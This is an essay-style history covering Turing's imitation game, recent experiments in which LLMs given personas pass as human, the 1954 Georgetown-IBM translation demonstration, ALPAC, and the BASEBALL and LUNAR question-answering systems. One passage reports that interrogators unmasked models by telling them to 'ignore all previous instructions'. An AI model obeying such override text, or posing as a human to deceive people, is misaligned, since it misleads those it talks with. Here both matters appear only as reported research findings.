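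One way to teach such a machine is by reward and punishment. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal makes it more likely to. Turing pointed out that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and ends up very sore. The machine would therefore also need a language in which to receive orders, perhaps a symbolic one. It would not need legs or even eyes. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education requires only some means of two-way communication.

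Turing had tried this with one child machine and taught it "a few things", but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected the teacher of a good learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, much as he had said in 1947, and this was his fullest reply to Lovelace.

### The test on the radio

Turing described the test again in January 1952, in the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* with Jefferson, Newman and the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. The BBC broadcast it on the 14th and the 23rd, and estimated that about 100,000 people heard it, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

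This version omits the woman and the comparison between two players. A jury questions one hidden respondent at a time, and the machine tries to pass as a man. It succeeds if it fools "a considerable proportion" of the jury, whose members should not be experts on machines. Each jury judges many times, and sometimes the respondent really is a man, because otherwise, Turing said, the jurors could answer "It must be a machine" every time without thinking. When Braithwaite asked whether he could ask the machine what it had had for breakfast, Turing replied, "Oh yes, anything." A juror could also say, as a barrister might, that the respondent was only pretending to be a man.

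Turing refused to define thinking. He said that if he had to, he could only call it "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter from those that don't, such as having the consistency of cold porridge. He suggested calling machines that passed "Grade A" machines, to avoid assuming that they thought. Some listeners complained to the BBC that the speakers never defined thinking.

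Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred", and Turing agreed: "at least 100 years, I should say." IEEE Spectrum cites this to reject as a myth the idea that he expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The 1950 forecast is consistent with his answer to Newman, because a machine that wins 30 per cent of five-minute games may be a long way from withstanding unlimited questions. But in the May 1951 talk Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man was answering, which sounds very much like passing. He seems to have become more cautious within eight months, or to have had a harder test in mind. The idea that IEEE Spectrum rejects is a fair account of what he said in 1951.

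### An experiment, or a thought experiment?

Gonçalves argues that Turing never meant the game as a practical test. In his paper, Turing doesn't specify the number of interrogators, keeps changing the players, and asks about computers that did not exist. The physicist Ernst Mach described thought experiments as working this way, by varying the conditions. On this reading, two of the games serve as controls because their outcome is already known. Men can pass as women well enough for a parlour game, and universality guarantees that a computer can imitate another discrete state machine. The outcome is open when a machine imitates a person. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, adds that Turing's talk of "doing the experiment" is best understood as a call to build a machine that can learn.

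However, the practical details Turing gave suggest that he meant the game as an experiment to be run. He wrote that its conditions could easily be met by using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. He specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. He said the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described". He worried that a human player with telepathic powers might correctly guess the suits of 130 playing cards out of 400 while a machine got 104, so he recommended a "telepathy-proof room". In 1952 he added repeated trials to stop a jury from always giving the same answer.

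Gonçalves is right that the game had to be a thought experiment in 1950, since no machine could play it, and that Turing uses it as one in most of the paper. But Turing also expected somebody to try it later, so those who do are not misreading him.

### A woman, or a human being?

The man's task in the game is to pass as a woman. When the machine first takes his part, the other player is still a woman, so on a literal reading the machine must also pass as a woman. Copeland names Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger, who both published on the question in 2000, as examples of this reading. It is attractive because the man and the machine have the same task, so one can compare their success directly. Gonçalves also takes the imitation of a woman seriously, as one of several variants, and links it to Jefferson's views on sex hormones.

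Copeland thinks the machine has to imitate a human being of either sex. The best evidence he gives in his introduction to Turing's paper is the later restatement of the game, in which a man plays B, leaving no woman for the machine to imitate or the interrogator to find. Sex plays no part in the game in Turing's 1951 talk, and in the 1952 version the machine pretends to be a man. In the second section of the paper, well before a man takes over as B, Turing also assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give "answers that would naturally be given by a man".

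Copeland still uses the game between the man and the woman as a baseline for the machine, because Turing asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often with the machine as with the man. This seems the best reading of the paper as a whole, though it means treating the opening description as careless, since Turing never said outright that the machine's task differed from the man's.

### Are tricks allowed?

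Gonçalves holds that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody built it specially to pass. He relies on a passage in the 1950 paper where Turing says a machine prepared by teaching will probably show human fallibility naturally, without special "coaching". He also quotes Turing's 1951 warning that somebody could arrange a machine's experiences so that its structure grew into a form planned in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine.

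The warning comes from *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, a lecture that Turing gave to a society in Manchester at about the time of his broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* Gonçalves cited the lecture correctly in his 2024 paper, but in 2025 he attributed the warning to the broadcast, whose published script contains nothing like it.

In a January 1952 discussion, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", such as pausing before it answered or misspelling words. He later added that any emotions a machine picked up through teaching would probably differ from human ones, so in an imitation test "it would have to do quite a bit of acting". His 1950 paper had already described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that gets its sums wrong on purpose.

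The two positions are compatible. The warning in the lecture is about how a machine acquires its abilities, since a teacher who plants the result has not shown that the machine can learn. The permission on the radio is about how a machine may behave during the questioning. Turing himself noticed some tension, and after the remark about coaching he asked the reader to reconcile it with an earlier passage, evidently the one about deliberate mistakes. He clearly hoped that a learning machine would win the game, but he never required contestants to be able to learn, and a rule against building a machine specifically to play the game would disqualify his own example.

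### How the prediction fared

No machine came close to meeting Turing's forecast by 2000. The Loebner Prize contests ran from 1991 to 2019 without any program winning the silver medal, which required fooling half of the judges in a three-player game, as Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues recount in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026). In 2014 the organisers of another event mistook the forecast for a pass mark and announced that a chatbot had passed. It posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and gaps in knowledge.

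The results changed with large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a format close to the 1952 version, with one hidden respondent and a five-minute limit. People judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, real humans only 67 per cent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, 22 per cent.

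Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then ran the three-player game. They recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 paid participants online. Each interrogator had a split screen with a human on one side and a machine on the other, and five minutes to talk to both. Some of the models received only brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. These are the results of 1,023 games:

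| Machine player | Interrogator chose the machine as the human | Interrogator was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it played against, and in both groups the margin was larger than chance would explain. ELIZA served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention, since guessing could have produced a score near 50 per cent. They identified it as the machine in about three games out of four.

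Turing's 70 per cent turns out to be an easy target. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama reached it overall, although they narrowly missed it with the students. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fell only seven points short, and less than three points short with the online participants. Since such an old program can almost reach the target, it does not demand much intelligence, at least when interrogators are as gentle as these were. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were right most often when they said something bizarre or told the player to ignore all previous instructions.

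Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early and much too low on storage, at least for these models. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. The persona also raises the question of tricks again. Gonçalves accepts that language models can now pass, but GPT-4.5 lost to the humans in most games when it wasn't told what sort of person to be. Giving it a persona looks a lot like special coaching, though the rules Turing gave on the radio allowed it.

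Temtsin and colleagues objected that nobody had followed Turing's instructions, and ran the game with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They also ran it with a man and a woman, to get the score that Copeland's reading requires. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but identified the man in only 16 of 37. (One sentence in their results swaps the two figures, but the abstract and the statistics match the order given here.) Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and games between the man and the woman lasted 24.

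They conclude that claims of a pass are premature, but their evidence does not support that conclusion. GPT-4-Turbo was an old model by 2026, and they instructed it to write formally and in no more than two sentences per answer. The length of a game did not significantly affect whether the interrogator was right. They also report a later trial by Jones and Bergen, which had 396 games and allowed 15 minutes for each. It used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Interrogators were right in only 41 per cent of games against GPT-5 with a persona, and 44 per cent against Llama.

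The New Zealand game between men and women gives a first figure for Turing's original standard: interrogators chose wrongly in 57 per cent of those games. GPT-4.5 at 73 per cent and GPT-5 at 59 per cent would beat that, and Llama would just miss it. The comparison is rough, because the players came from different groups and 37 games leave a wide margin of error. Neither team has yet tested a model newer than GPT-4-Turbo in an untimed game and compared it with men and women playing under the same conditions.

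## The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration of 1954

The first large effort to make computers handle human language was machine translation. It owed little to Turing. In a 1948 report, he had listed translation among the fields that might suit a thinking machine, but the report was still unpublished. The Americans who started the work took their ideas from wartime codebreaking and from the new mathematical theory of communication. The US government funded the work because of the Cold War. It wanted to know what Soviet scientists were publishing and had too few people who could read Russian.

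### Weaver's memorandum

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician in charge of science grants at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to ask whether a computer might translate. In their letters (Weaver and Wiener, 1947), Weaver admitted that he knew nothing official about the new methods of codebreaking but had guessed a good deal. He thought of a Russian article as "really written in English" and then coded in strange symbols. Wiener replied that the idea was premature because the boundaries of words differ too much between languages and a verb like "get" carries too many meanings. Weaver suggested storing the combinations. A vocabulary of 2,000 words, with every pair of them ("get up", "get over") counted as a word, comes to four million entries, which he called "not so formidable a number to a modern computer".

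Storing a dictionary of four million entries was a formidable task for the computers of the next decade. The 250 dictionary entries of the 1954 demonstration took up about 6,000 of the 8,192 places on the machine's magnetic drums. At that rate, four million entries would have filled the drums of nearly 12,000 such machines.

Weaver set out the idea at more length in *Translation* (1949), a memorandum for about two hundred acquaintances. It opens with a wartime story about a mathematician who enciphered a Turkish message of about a hundred words and gave it to a colleague to test a deciphering technique. The colleague knew no Turkish and was not told what language the message was in. He came back the next day thinking he had failed, but his string of letters, with small corrections, was the original text. Weaver concluded that statistical patterns, such as how often letters occur together,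 must be partly the same in all languages. The story supports less than he wanted, since the colleague recovered the Turkish without knowing what it meant.

The memorandum's most practical suggestion concerns words with several meanings. Someone reading a book through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. If the hole also shows *N* words on either side, and *N* is large enough, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver wanted researchers to measure how large *N* had to be for different kinds of writing, and expected a small *N* to be enough in chemistry or engineering.

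Weaver also made more ambitious suggestions. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories had just published a mathematical theory of communication that covered codes as well as telephone lines, and Weaver was tempted to regard a Chinese book as an English one written in the "Chinese code". He thought perfect translation was almost certainly impossible, but that translation with a stated percentage of error could almost certainly be achieved. He thought the most promising approach was to look for a universal language beneath the existing ones. He compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from separate towers, who could talk easily if they went down to a shared basement.

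### Building the demonstration

MIT held the first conference on machine translation in June 1952. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the whole field then amounted to about three full-time workers and $10,000 a year. One guest was Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington. He had been Eisenhower's interpreter during the war and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. According to Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Dostert arrived sceptical and left convinced that a small working experiment would be more useful than further theory. He took the idea to his friend Thomas J. Watson of IBM.

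Paul Garvin, a linguist at Dostert's institute, devised the translation scheme. Before anyone programmed it, the Georgetown team tried it on people in Washington who knew no Russian. Each volunteer received a Russian sentence, a set of dictionary cards and a list of instructions. According to *Language Translation by Machine* (Macdonald, 1954), they produced the correct English after about five minutes. They were doing the same job as Turing's clerk, who worked from a book of rules. Peter Sheridan of IBM then turned the rules into a program of about 2,400 instructions.

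The program ran on the IBM 701, which customers used for nuclear physics, rocket trajectories and weather forecasts. The computer took up about as much space as a tennis court, but its drums held only about 295,000 bits, less than twice the capacity Turing gave for the Manchester machine.

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences in Roman letters onto cards, and the IBM 701 computer printed an English translation every six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reported more than sixty translated sentences, while Sheridan's *Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (1955) reported two hundred. Hutchins found 61 different sentences in the surviving lists, so the lower figure is probably right for that day, and Sheridan may have included other runs.

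### Three codes and six rules

The dictionary had 250 items, some of them whole Russian words and others stems or endings. Each item had one or two English meanings and three codes. One code determined which of six rules the program applied to that item. The other two were cues, which the rules for neighbouring items looked for. As Macdonald lists them, the rules worked like this:

| Rule code | What the program checks | What it does |
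|---|---|---|
| 110 | Does the word before carry cue 21? | If so, swaps the two words |
| 121 | Does the next item carry cue 221 or 222? | Takes the first meaning for 221, the second for 222 |
| 131 | Does the word before carry cue 23? | If so, takes the second meaning. If not, takes the first and reverses the order |
| 141 | Does the word before carry cue 241 or 242? | Takes the first meaning for 241, the second for 242 |
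| 151 | Does the word after carry cue 25? | If so, takes the second meaning. If not, takes the first |
| asterisks | Nothing | Takes the first meaning and keeps the order |

For example, the Russian for "major general" is *gyeneral mayor*. The entry for *mayor* has rule code 110 and the entry for *gyeneral* has cue 21, so the program swaps the two words. The preposition *o* in *nauka o* can mean "about" or "of". Its entry has rule code 141 and the entry for *nauka* ("science") has cue 242, so the program takes the second meaning and prints "science of".

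Rule 131 mostly handled case endings. Russian often uses an ending where English uses a preposition, so the program had to translate the ending as "of" or "by" and put that word before the noun. If the noun already had a preposition, the preposition's cue 23 made the program print nothing for the ending.

### One sentence through the machine

Journalists liked this sentence: *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu.*

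The program first looked up every word. For *ugla*, it used the first letter to find where the entries under U began on the drum. It compared the word with those entries letter by letter and kept the longest match, the stem *ugl-*. It then looked up the remaining *-a* among the endings. The British researchers Andrew Booth and Richard Richens had proposed a similar method in 1948, but theirs dropped letters from the end of a word until the rest matched an entry.

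The program then copied the English meanings and codes into fast memory and applied the rules from left to right:

| Russian item | Possible English | What the program found | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *vyelyichyina* | magnitude | asterisks | magnitude |
| *ugl-* | coal / angle | 121, and the ending *-a* has cue 222 | angle |
| *-a* | of / nothing | 131, with no cue 23 before it | of angle |
| *opryedyelyayetsya* | is determined | asterisks | is determined |
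| *otnoshyenyi-* | relation / the relation | 151, and the next word has cue 25 | the relation |
| *-yem* | by / nothing | 131, with no cue 23 before it | by the relation |
| *dlyin-*, *-i* | length; of / nothing | 131 for the ending, with no cue 23 | of length |
| *dug-*, *-i* | arc; of / nothing | 131 for the ending, with no cue 23 | of arc |
| *k* | to / for | 121, and *radyius-* has cue 221 | to |
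| *radyius-* | radius | asterisks | radius |
| *-u* | to / nothing | 131, and *k* has cue 23 | nothing |

The printer produced "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." If the second word had been *uglya*, its ending would have supplied cue 221 and the program would have chosen "coal". The rule is correct Russian grammar, since the words for "angle" and "coal" take different endings here.

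The program did not parse sentences. None of its codes marked a word as a noun or a verb, and it never identified the subject. It also did not represent a sentence's meaning formally or draw any conclusion from it. It could be said to understand language only in the sense that it produced a fitting reply.

### How Garvin chose the sentences

Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They produce starch out of potatoes" and "Starch is produced out of potatoes". With more nouns in the dictionary, the program could have translated many more sentences like these. The sentences on general topics, which the newspapers preferred, depended on codes written specifically for them.

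The dictionary gave the verb *yavlyayetsya* two meanings, "appears" and "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking the word just before the verb. "Vladimir" had the code for "appears", which gave "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." "Understanding" had the code for "constitutes", for a sentence about international understanding as an important factor in politics. A sentence stating that Vladimir was an important factor would therefore have come out as "Vladimir appears an important factor." In another sentence the subject was "science", but the word before the verb was "compounds", so Garvin put the code on "compounds".

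The sample had no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause, and nearly all its verbs were in the third person. No item had more than two English meanings. Russian has no words for "a" and "the", so supplying them in English is a serious problem for any translator. Garvin mostly avoided this problem by choosing sentences that needed few of them.

Other researchers suspected that the machine had simply stored whole sentences. The Georgetown group denied any deception, and the program did run as they described. The codes support Hutchins's judgment that the program really translated the chemistry sentences, within their patterns, but that Garvin designed the other entries for the demonstration.

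### Headlines, forecasts and money

The story made front pages across the United States. One headline was "Robot brain translates Russian into King's English", and a reporter for the *Christian Science Monitor* credited the machine with "a nonchalant attitude of assumed intellectual achievement". *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) reprints a more careful editorial from the same newspaper two days later. The editorial writer pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words, and wondered whether the translations might be as stiff as the starch in one of the examples.

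Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. This was narrower than a promise to solve all translation, and he also called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers made their first short flights. But he told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had needed six rules for 250 items, or about one for every 42, so Dostert was assuming that each rule would cover far more words, 200 on average, in a much larger vocabulary. Garvin's special codes for words like "compounds" suggested that each rule would instead cover fewer.

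Georgetown did not get official support until June 1956, according to Hutchins (2004) in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Soviet interest in machine translation seems to have prompted the first grant. The National Science Foundation made the grant, but the money came from the Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's. Funding began at about $400,000 over three years, and nearly $1.5 million followed. The new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months, then abandoned them.

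Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration too. By 1956 they had a program for translating English into Russian, with a vocabulary of 952 English words. Unlike Garvin, they recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, so they could extend the program to new subjects. Bar-Hillel estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working full-time on machine translation worldwide, at a cost of $3 million a year. Some of their work later contributed to parsing methods and programming languages.

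### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel became the first person to hold a post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. In late 1958 he visited most of the American groups and became convinced that they were pursuing the wrong goal. He explained why in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey, using a short story about a boy called Little John who hunts for his toy box and is delighted to find it. The story gives the box's location in the sentence "The box was in the pen."

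"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and many languages use different words for the two. A reader knows at once that John's box is in a playpen. Grammar does not settle this, because "pen" is a noun in both senses. The story doesn't mention sizes either, so according to Bar-Hillel, the reader relies on already knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen.

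He gave the same answer to Weaver's proposal to resolve a word's meaning by looking at more of the words around it. Someone who has read a whole book may well understand its middle word, but only by bringing knowledge to the text. A computer with the same words but without that knowledge could still fail to determine the meaning. Counting which words occur nearby does not solve the problem either. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain exactly the same words, but the pen is a writing tool in the first and probably an enclosure in the second.

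When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know an unlimited number of facts because they can infer new ones. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. In 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right facts when it needed them.

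He also warned against taking encouragement from partial success. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. If a program settled all but four words, and each of those still had three possible translations, only about eighty versions would remain. But the remaining words would be the hard ones, and he expected them to take many times the effort of all the rest.

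Bar-Hillel argued convincingly that translating some sentences requires facts that are not in the text, but his argument about machines is weaker. He showed that nobody could write down all the facts one by one and that nobody yet knew how to automate the inferences. It does not follow, as he claimed, that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen".

He advised pairing the machine with a human editor. When a program could not resolve an ambiguity, it should print the alternatives and let the editor choose. He particularly disliked programs that always picked the most frequent translation, because their output would read smoothly even where it was wrong. Oettinger (1963), who led translation research at Harvard, agreed with the main points of this critique and blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the inflated hopes.

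### What statistics and neural networks changed

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM returned to Weaver's comparison with codes. They treated a French sentence *F* as an English sentence *E* that had passed through a noisy channel, and looked for the *E* that made

*P*(*E*) × *P*(*F* | *E*)

as large as possible. *P*(*E*) measures how likely the sentence is as English, and *P*(*F* | *E*) how likely it is that the English would come out as that French. The program estimated both from examples, mainly the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, so nobody had to attach codes to words by hand. But systems of this kind relied on frequencies and short stretches of text, and most pens in print are for writing. Bar-Hillel's sentence was still a natural one for them to get wrong.

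Neural translation systems, which replaced statistical ones from the mid-2010s, adjust very large numbers of connections as they train on text. They interpret each word using the whole passage, including its word order. Large language models now translate the story of Little John correctly. That sentence alone is poor evidence because it is famous and has surely appeared in their training text, but they also handle new sentences of the same type.

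Bar-Hillel was therefore wrong that no program could do this, but his claim that translation needs knowledge of the world has held up better. Models trained on enough writing learn a lot about the sizes and uses of things, including much of what he wanted his encyclopedia to supply. Philosophers still argue about whether to call this knowledge. Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth mistakes also applies to neural systems, which can produce fluent sentences that change the original's meaning.

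### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies funding the research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, to assess its results. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired it, and Oettinger was a member. By the time the committee reported in 1966, the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work.

The committee compared machine and human translation on three counts:

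- **Cost.** Government agencies paid human translators between $9 and $66 per thousand words. Machine translation with human editing cost the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division $36. Unedited output was cheaper to produce but slower to read, so the committee calculated that human translation became the better bargain once a document had more than about twenty readers.
- **Speed.** The Air Force's machine translations took 109 days on average, mostly because of editing and production, while its outside translators took at least 65.
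- **Quality.** In one test, readers of unedited machine output were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

The psychologist John Carroll also ran an experiment for the committee with three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Readers rated how clear each translated sentence was. They then saw what the original said and rated how much new information it gave them. The human translations did better on both measures.

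ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It also found no shortage of translators that would justify the expense. It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, without expecting quick practical results, and funding aids for human translators, such as automated glossaries. The agencies acted on the negative conclusions more readily than on the recommendations, and large-scale American funding for machine translation virtually ended.

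The committee unfairly compared sentences from the 1954 program with the output of later systems. It found the older sentences more readable and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". As Hutchins objects, Garvin had built the 1954 program around a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever text they were given. The committee's figures on cost and speed did not depend on this comparison, though.

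A stronger complaint from critics is that the committee considered little beyond the American government's need to read Russian science. It paid hardly any attention to businesses, or to countries and organisations that have to publish the same text in several languages. The European Commission, which had to do this, began using the translation program Systran in 1976. Systran's designer, Peter Toma, had worked on machine translation at Georgetown.

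## BASEBALL and LUNAR, two systems that answered questions from stored facts

A translation program has to handle text on any subject, which is why Bar-Hillel thought it would need a universal encyclopedia. A question-answering program can be limited to one subject, so its programmers can store all the facts it will need in advance. BASEBALL, from 1961, held the results of one season of American baseball. LUNAR, ten years later, held chemical analyses of the rocks that Apollo 11 brought back from the Moon. Both programs turned an English question into a formal query, ran it on the stored data and printed the result.

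### A season of American League games

In *Baseball* (1961), Green, Wolf and colleagues described a program they had written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with money from the US Army, Navy and Air Force. They expected executives, military commanders and scientists would one day want to question computers in ordinary English. The game was a convenient place to start because its data were simple and a small vocabulary was enough.

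The data listed the month, day, place, teams and score of every American League game in one year. The program stored them like an outline, with months at the top, places under each month, and games under each place. The team wrote the program in IPL-V, a list-processing language, so it used chains of linked symbols instead of fixed tables of numbers.

The dictionary gave each word a part of speech and, usually, a meaning, though "the", "did" and "play" had none. Most meanings were an attribute with a value. "Red Sox" meant *Team = Red Sox*, and "who" meant *Team = ?*, so nobody could use "who" to ask about a pitcher or an umpire. "Boston" could mean either the place or the team, and its entry named a subroutine that used the context to choose between them.

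The program used these entries to build a "specification list", a set of attributes and values that represented the meaning of the whole question. Green and colleagues contrasted this with translation, where a program needs to settle a meaning only as far as it affects the wording in the other language.

### "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7?"

An operator punched this question on cards, and the program read it in as a list of words. It looked up each word and replaced any idiom, such as "Red Sox", with a single entry. It then determined the part of speech of any ambiguous word. This question has none, but "score" can be a noun or a verb, and the program treated it as a verb only if the question had no other main verb.

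Next the program bracketed the phrases, working from the end of the question to the beginning. Square brackets mark noun phrases and round ones mark prepositional phrases:

*Where did [the Red Sox] play (on [July 7])?*

The noun phrase between "did" and "play" is the subject. The program also checked for a question word and found "where", so the question did not call for a yes-or-no answer.

The next stage collected the meanings of the phrases into the specification list:

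- Place = ?
- Team = Red Sox
- Month = July
- Day = 7

The program printed this list so that the questioner could check it for mistakes. It then searched for a game that matched every line, with a question mark matching any value. In a sample record that Green and colleagues printed, the Red Sox beat the Yankees 5–3 in Boston on 7 July. July, the 7th and the Red Sox all match, and "Boston" replaces the question mark. The program printed its findings as an outline rather than an English sentence. If no game had matched, it would have printed "NO DATA".

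Grammar hardly matters in this example, since a program that just picked out "where", "Red Sox", "July" and "7" would have built the same list. The bracketing matters more for "Who beat the Yankees on July 4?" The dictionary entry for "beat" marks the subject as the winning team and the object as the losing team, which gives *Team (winning) = ?* and *Team (losing) = Yankees*. In "Who did the Yankees beat on July 4?" the subject is the phrase between "did" and "beat", so the Yankees become the winning team. A program that only looked for familiar words could not tell these questions apart.

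Some questions needed more than one search. The stored data did not include the answer to "On how many days in July did eight teams play?", so the program first listed the teams that had played on each day in July and counted them. It then searched this list for days with a count of eight and counted those days. BASEBALL also worked out winners from the scores, and home teams from the place and the two teams. These inferences were modest, and each depended on a routine that somebody had written for it.

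### What BASEBALL refused

The program did not accept:

- questions with more than one clause
- the words "and", "or" and "not"
- words such as "most" and "highest"
- questions about sequences, such as "Did the Red Sox ever win six games in a row?"

Green and colleagues estimated that this still left millions of meaningful questions, even with no number longer than two digits, though most would differ only in a date, a team or a score. One of the hardest they listed was whether every team had played at least once in each park in each month. A questioner could also split a forbidden question into several simple ones.

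Green and colleagues called the restrictions temporary and expected no important difficulty in adding "and", "not" and "most". Their own discussion of "Did the Red Sox win most of their games in July?" suggests that this was optimistic. The question might mean whether the team won more than half of the games it played in July, or whether more than half of its wins that year came in July. They knew of five meanings. They admitted that choosing among them depends on a much larger context than the question, and thought the best improvement would be to let the computer ask the questioner which one was meant.

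BASEBALL's designers reported no trial with outside users and no count of failures, so it is hard to say how well the program handled questions they had not anticipated. They tried to keep it general by confining the baseball knowledge to the dictionary and a few special routines, and they hoped it could move to a subject such as voting records. But they had not yet tried this, and they wrote that they could not be sure it would work until they did.

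### Fifteen programs by 1965

Robert Simmons of the System Development Corporation in California reviewed the field in *Answering English Questions by Computer* (1965). HOPL's *DEACON*, a page in an online history of programming languages, reprints his abstract and part of his text. Simmons found fifteen experimental systems that were running, almost all of them less than five years old. They included conversation machines, programs that made up sentences about pictures, and programs that translated English into logical notation. He sorted the systems into four groups, which were those that used data stored in lists, as BASEBALL did, those that used pictures, those that used ordinary text, and those that drew inferences.

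BASEBALL was an early example of the first group, and its method was ordinary for that group. According to William Woods, who later designed LUNAR, programmers before 1967 usually chose a format for the stored answers and then turned the question into a pattern to match against it, often by improvised procedures. Other programs processed the question less. HOPL's *The Oracle* describes a 1960 program that compared a question with stored sentences and printed the one that matched. It did not recognise synonyms, so given the sentence "The teacher eats lunch at noon", it could not answer a question about what the teacher did at twelve o'clock.

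DEACON, a system at General Electric, went further than BASEBALL in two ways. It could read its data in English, whereas BASEBALL, according to a 1964 review reprinted by HOPL, could read only the questions in English. When DEACON found two readings of a sentence, it usually chose the one that fitted the stored data.

Simmons concluded that systems with a database had moved from initial research to early development. He thought the hard problems for more general programs were measuring meaning, dealing with ambiguity, translating into formal languages and searching large tree structures. His next project was a dictionary that recorded facts about the world, for example that cows eat grass and that grass doesn't eat. In 1965 the computer's fast memory limited it to two or three hundred words, but he wanted up to fifty thousand. When his group presented it at a conference, Gerard Salton, a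 specialist in information retrieval, complained that such a system would run nicely on "fish" until somebody mentioned whales. He said BASEBALL would have similar trouble if a new team appeared.

### NASA's Moon rocks

In the summer of 1970 Jeffrey Warner, from the NASA laboratory that received the lunar samples, visited Woods at Harvard. Woods (2010) recalled in *The Right Tools* that Warner asked for a system that would let lunar scientists question his data directly. Woods took the project to the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Ronald Kaplan, Bonnie Nash-Webber and others worked on it with him. The system ran on a PDP-10 computer.

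Without LUNAR, a geologist who wanted to know how much aluminium the high-alkali rocks contained would have had to learn the database's file names and record layout, and also that it called these rocks TYPEAS and listed aluminium as an oxide. Woods (1978) reported in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering* that the finished system had a dictionary of about 3,500 words, a table of 13,000 chemical analyses and a document index with about 10,000 entries.

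Before turning to moon rocks, Woods had already applied his method to two other subjects, something the BASEBALL team had only hoped to do with its program. For his 1967 doctoral thesis he worked out how to interpret questions about airline flights, and he later implemented the method, though without a real database. He then wanted to try it on data that nobody had arranged with questions in mind. He used the rules of his own English grammar because they were the handiest, and his program answered questions such as how many arrows led out of a given point in the grammar's diagram.

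### A parser with a memory

That diagram was Woods's best-known invention, the augmented transition network, or ATN. He wanted an alternative to the context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace one category with a string of words and categories wherever it occurs. One rule might turn "sentence" into a noun phrase, a verb and an optional second noun phrase. But "wash" takes an object and "sleep" doesn't, so each kind of verb needs its own rule. Singular subjects also need singular verbs, which makes four rules. Each further distinction can double part of the grammar again, and Woods thought a detailed grammar of English might need thousands of rules and produce hundreds of parses for a single sentence.

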